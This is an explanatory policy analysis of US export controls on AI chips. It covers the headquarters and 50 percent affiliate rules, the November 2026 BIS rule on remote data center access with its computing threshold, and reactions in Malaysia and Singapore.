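Under the 2023 headquarters rule, a seller needs a license to send high-end chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even if the company is not on a blacklist and the chips are going to Singapore. BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance issued in May 2026.

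The rule works well for known corporate groups. Any subsidiary that Alibaba sets up in Singapore, for example, will still have a parent in Hangzhou. The rule works less well for a private company with one shareholder, because the seller has to rely mostly on the documents the buyer provides. Singapore requires companies to record who controls them, but only the authorities can see the register.

After November 2023, Megaspeed's ownership documents led to Tan, a Singaporean. If he was the real owner, the headquarters rule did not apply. If he was holding the company for a Chinese parent, it did, but a salesperson in California could not have learned this from the share register. The seller would have had to ask where a company with $5.7 million had found billions, who made its decisions, and why its owner had changed that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access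 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data center rule of that November, now requires chip exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

### The 50 percent rule

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the Entity List to companies that listed organizations own. Until then, a listing covered an organization's branch offices but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) acknowledges that listed organizations could evade the controls by founding new companies abroad, and that BIS was spending a great deal of effort listing those companies afterward.

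Under the new rule, the restrictions on a listed organization automatically apply to any foreign company in which listed organizations together hold at least 50 percent. Two listed firms with 25 percent each are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the restrictions apply to A and therefore also to B, even though the listed firm's economic share in B is only a quarter.

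The automatic restriction no longer applies if a listed firm cuts its stake to 49 percent. BIS therefore treats a significant minority holding, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for more checking. An exporter that cannot find out the percentage must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception that fits. An exporter that gets the percentage wrong and ships without a license is liable even if the mistake was honest.

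The 50 percent rule moves some work back to exporters. While it is in force, they must check the published names and also investigate a buyer's shareholders, in countries where such records may be secret. BIS argues that companies already do this for Treasury Department sanctions, which have long used the same threshold. Banks and large manufacturers do, but a small server reseller may never have done it.

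The headquarters rule and the 50 percent rule would have had different effects on the companies in this section:

| Company | Headquarters rule | 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, before its own listing | Applies only if its real parent is in China | Applies only if listed organizations own at least half |
| A majority-owned Inspur subsidiary in Singapore | Applies | Applies |
| Aivres | Does not cover its purchases inside the United States | Does not apply, because Aivres is an American company |
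| Nettrix, before its own listing | Adds nothing, because chips sent to China needed a license anyway | Applies only if listed organizations own at least half |

The 50 percent rule would have been most useful against ordinary subsidiaries of listed groups, because BIS would not have had to list many of them one at a time. But nothing published about Megaspeed's owners shows that the rule would have covered the company.

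### A rule in suspension

The 50 percent rule was in force for only about six weeks. It took effect at the end of September 2025, with a 60-day grace period for certain transactions. BIS suspended it before the grace period ended, from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended past that date, through January 10, 2027. When BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks later, it therefore had to name each of the seven companies it wanted to cover. A new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be covered until BIS named it too, although a supplier that knew the goods were for Megaspeed would still need a license.

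The extension was part of the trade truce between the United States and China, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China made a matching concession by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months from November 10. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attributed the decision to the latest trade talks. The 50 percent rule is valuable in a negotiation because it would affect the subsidiaries of so many Chinese companies. Exporters therefore cannot be sure whether it will apply in six months.

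### Listed nuclear organizations

A nuclear weapons program cannot escape a listing by changing its name. Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory began as the Engineering Research Laboratories and became the Khan Research Laboratories in 1981, but the centrifuges stayed at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Moving such a plant takes years, because staff must be relocated or retrained and new halls must be built, and the construction may be visible in satellite images. An Entity List entry for an enrichment plant or a reactor can therefore remain accurate for decades.

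The companies that buy for these programs are as easy to replace as chip smugglers' companies. Pakistan used TEAM Industries for its first order of British inverters and Weargate for the next one. A more recent example from Pakistan's missile and drone programs is the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which has been on the Entity List since 2014. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that it kept buying American goods through other companies that disguised the end user. In October 2024 BIS added some of these companies to the list, including Metal Paint Products and Zaheer & Sons.

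Front companies are still less useful to a nuclear program than to a chip buyer. An inverter is of little use to Pakistan's weapons program until it reaches an enrichment plant, and intelligence agencies know where to look for such plants. Officials who find a suspicious purchase can check whether it fits the needs of a site they already watch. A company that orders AI chips can also be their final user. It can rent space in an ordinary data center, install the servers and sell computing power within months, so officials may have no older, better-known organization to connect it to.

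Some chip buyers are universities and research institutions, which can't be re-founded under another name any more than a nuclear laboratory can. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that C4ADS found in Chinese government records that such institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials. A university needs only a few dozen chips for a useful research cluster, and they fit in a handful of servers. A distributor would have little reason to question an order for four AI servers, whereas the maker of a centrifuge valve might ask why a trading company wanted one.

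## The November 2026 data center rule: a catch-all for computing power

Alibaba could use Megaspeed's Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without importing or owning them. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, data centers could therefore serve customers in countries to which exporting the hardware would have required a license.

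BIS first tried to narrow this gap with its existing catch-all rules. On May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that an exporter might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already had the chips might also need a license if it began using them this way. But an exporter can hardly know what its customer's customer will do with a model that does not exist yet. The policy also would not have stopped Alibaba from renting the chips to train a shopping assistant.

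In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would control remote access directly (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, instead controls the chip according to who will use it and leaves the rental itself outside the definition of an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it.

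### Who needs a license

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a license to export an AI chip if it knows that a data center will use the chip to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese customers. "Chinese" here means any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same requirement applies to sending a chip from one foreign country to another or transferring it within one. The data center can be in any foreign country, including Germany and Malaysia.

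"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly. It will review license applications case by case, so it will not automatically refuse an application because the customer is Chinese.

The control covers chips, servers, and related software and technology. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this control has no such exemption. A Taiwanese server builder therefore cannot avoid the control by putting a controlled chip into its own machine.

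BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, from the rule because it does not think they pose the same threat. Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it also does not appear to cover chips that a company installs and rents out inside the United States.

### How much computing is "significant"

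The limit is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed that BIS uses for single chips, added up over all the chips to which Chinese customers have access. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The chips would cost about $19 million, and the servers would draw nearly a megawatt, not counting cooling. A data center using Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, would reach the limit at about 330 chips.

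Chinese developers can still do serious work below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run on 758 chips would take about five months. That is feasible, though slow for a company competing with laboratories that use tens of thousands of chips at once.

TPP measures speed, so a limit set in TPP does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than a thousand times as much computing.

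The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore can't put 500 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of two buildings, run them as one system and claim to be below the limit. But a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, for a total of 7,000. Training one model that way would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model across the ten sites would be much easier, since each user's request can go to any of them. Whether dividing requests this way counts as linking depends on how BIS reads "balance workloads". Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how sites are added together.

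### Later changes of use

Suppose a Malaysian company has 4,000 H100s in Johor and rents 600 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 600 chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, so the company is below the limit. It rents another 300 to a start-up in Singapore. If Alibaba then buys the start-up, the Chinese total rises to 900 chips and about 14.2 million TPP. The data center now needs a license, even though no chip has moved and nobody has signed a new rental contract.

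The rule covers this case because export law counts a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, even if they took no part in the original export. The exporter is responsible for what it knew at the time of the sale.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and a pending application does not meet this requirement. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so at that pace an operator would have to apply by about December 17, four weeks after the rule appeared. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, so an operator that waits to see whether BIS changes it will probably apply too late.

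An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. Applying also reveals the operator's past business with Chinese customers to BIS. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes significant but "contestable" claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind. An operator that believed its rentals were lawful under the 2009 opinion might hesitate to describe them to BIS, which also investigates violations.

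### Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The rule's second main provision requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It covers these countries because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

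Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States do not need a license under this provision if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion does not apply to the control on Chinese customers. The following examples show how the two provisions work together with the older headquarters rule. They assume that the seller knows the facts and that the customers want to train AI models.

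| Owner and location of the data center | Chinese customers | License for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| American company, Malaysia | None | No, but the exporter reports the sale |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, Malaysia | Rent 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customers |
| German company, Germany | Rent 500 H100s | No |
| German company, Germany | Rent 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customers |
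| Alibaba subsidiary, Germany | Any number | Yes, because of the parent company |

A third provision applies to chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced chip they made for an outside designer was a controlled data center chip, unless the designer was approved or they could show that it wasn't. The new rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a country for which AI chips need a license. Without this change, a Chinese company could set up a design firm in Singapore, for example, and order its own AI chips from TSMC.

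The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

### Compared with the nuclear catch-all

In the nuclear catch-all, the phrase "used in an enrichment plant" refers to a rare kind of facility. A pump maker can ask once, before the sale, whether the pump is going to one, because the facility will remain an enrichment plant for the life of the pump.

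Whether a chip is "used in a data center serving a Chinese-owned customer" depends on a business relationship, which can change in a day. An honest answer that a cloud company gives its supplier in March may be wrong in April. A satellite can't detect the change, because the building and its power consumption may look the same.

Enrichment companies, like cloud providers, have foreign customers. An electricity company can send its uranium to a plant in another country and pay for enrichment without owning a centrifuge. Governments license the enriched uranium it gets back, and IAEA inspectors account for it. A cloud customer who trains a model gets back a file of model weights, for which BIS no longer has a general license requirement, so BIS has to regulate the computing instead.

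### What a cloud company has to monitor

Counting chips is the easiest part. Cloud companies bill by use, so they know how much each account is using at any moment. To comply, an operator would have to add up the TPP for all its Chinese customers, including at any linked sites, and stop new rentals before the total passed 12 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest, which would also make the total easier to prove.

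Establishing which customers are Chinese is harder. The operator needs to know each customer's ultimate parent and to learn promptly when that changes. It could require customers to report changes of ownership, but a customer that wants to hide its owner will not comply.

The rule also covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask whether its customer is renting the chips to someone else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. In such an arrangement, the landlord supplies space and electricity, a second company operates the chips, and a third uses them. The landlord may never see the final user's name, and the chip seller is one step further removed from that user.

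The exemption for recommender systems creates a different problem, because a social media company can use the same rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. ByteDance, for example, does both kinds of work. An operator that relies on the exemption would need evidence of what the customer is running, but many customers rent computing on the understanding that the operator will not look at what they run. Patterns of use may help, since training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them. Such a pattern would give the operator a reason to question the customer, but it would not prove that the customer is training a model.

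Exporters have less to monitor but must decide with less information. Before selling to a data center, a server builder would have to ask who its tenants are, who owns them, and how much computing they have reserved. If a new data center has no tenants yet, the exporter could require the buyer to promise to apply for a license before taking on too many Chinese customers. Nobody can verify that promise when it is made, but it would make it harder for the buyer to claim later that it did not know about the rule.

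### Objections and replies

BIS issued the 132-page rule without giving companies advance notice or a chance to comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison Foerster writes that lawyers had expected only some of the changes, and that the unexpected ones will have major effects on many industries. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies that now need licenses. BIS could argue that early notice would have let Chinese customers sign long contracts and cloud companies stockpile chips. That explains why the rule took effect at once, but not why operators must get a license within 90 days under definitions that BIS may still revise.

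BIS defends the substance of the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Since 2023 a supplier has needed a license to sell an advanced chip to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, and it made little sense to let the same subsidiary rent the same chip from a neighbor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a similar point in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been using such loopholes for years and calling the rule an important step.

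Renting chips is arguably safer than selling them, because the owner can cut off a tenant, while nobody can take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen. But the owner will do so only if it knows who the tenant is and is willing to lose the income. Megaspeed would have lost its anchor customer by doing so. The rule strengthens the case for renting if it makes operators identify their tenants, because a government could then have access cut off when it had a reason to.

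The rule is harder to reconcile with the administration's own sales policy. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for sale to China, so a limit of 758 H100s in a Malaysian data center looks very strict. The rule makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China but which Chinese companies could rent abroad.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. Its data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The projects at risk are those that depend on Chinese demand for AI, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Lenders were nervous even before the rule came out. On November 13, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, *Malaysia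 says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centers that serve third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had an official account of the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

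Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating on December 1, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking mainly about chips made in Malaysia, while the rule is aimed mainly at chips that data centers import and rent out, so his answer does not settle whether Malaysia would help the United States identify the Chinese customers of a Malaysian cloud company.

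Singapore offered more practical help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips. Companies book the sales in Singapore and mostly send the goods straight to other countries. Wong expected some effect on this trade but thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips Singaporean companies use themselves.

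BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A supplier of enrichment equipment can refuse to sell until the buyer's government promises safeguards, but the United States is trying to get cooperation from governments whose data centers already have large numbers of AI chips.

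### Can BIS administer it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. BIS must now administer the rule with a depleted licensing staff.

The number of applications may be manageable. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects needed four licenses a year, BIS would receive 468 more applications, about 1.5 percent of its 2025 caseload. Smaller buyers could add many more, because BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention an exemption for small orders, which the Diffusion Rule had. Without one, a bank in Singapore or a university in Brazil would need a license for a few servers. Data center applications would also take unusually long to judge,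 because an officer has to examine the buyer, its customers and their owners.

Checking compliance afterward is a bigger problem. Inspecting the hardware will not help much, because the evidence of who is using it is in the operator's access logs, rental contracts and payment records. BIS could require regular reports on Chinese customers' computing as a condition of each license and have auditors compare them with the operator's invoices. For operators that never applied for a license, it would need a tip, an intelligence report or a foreign government willing to demand the records, so an offer like Singapore's may help BIS more than another hardware inspection.
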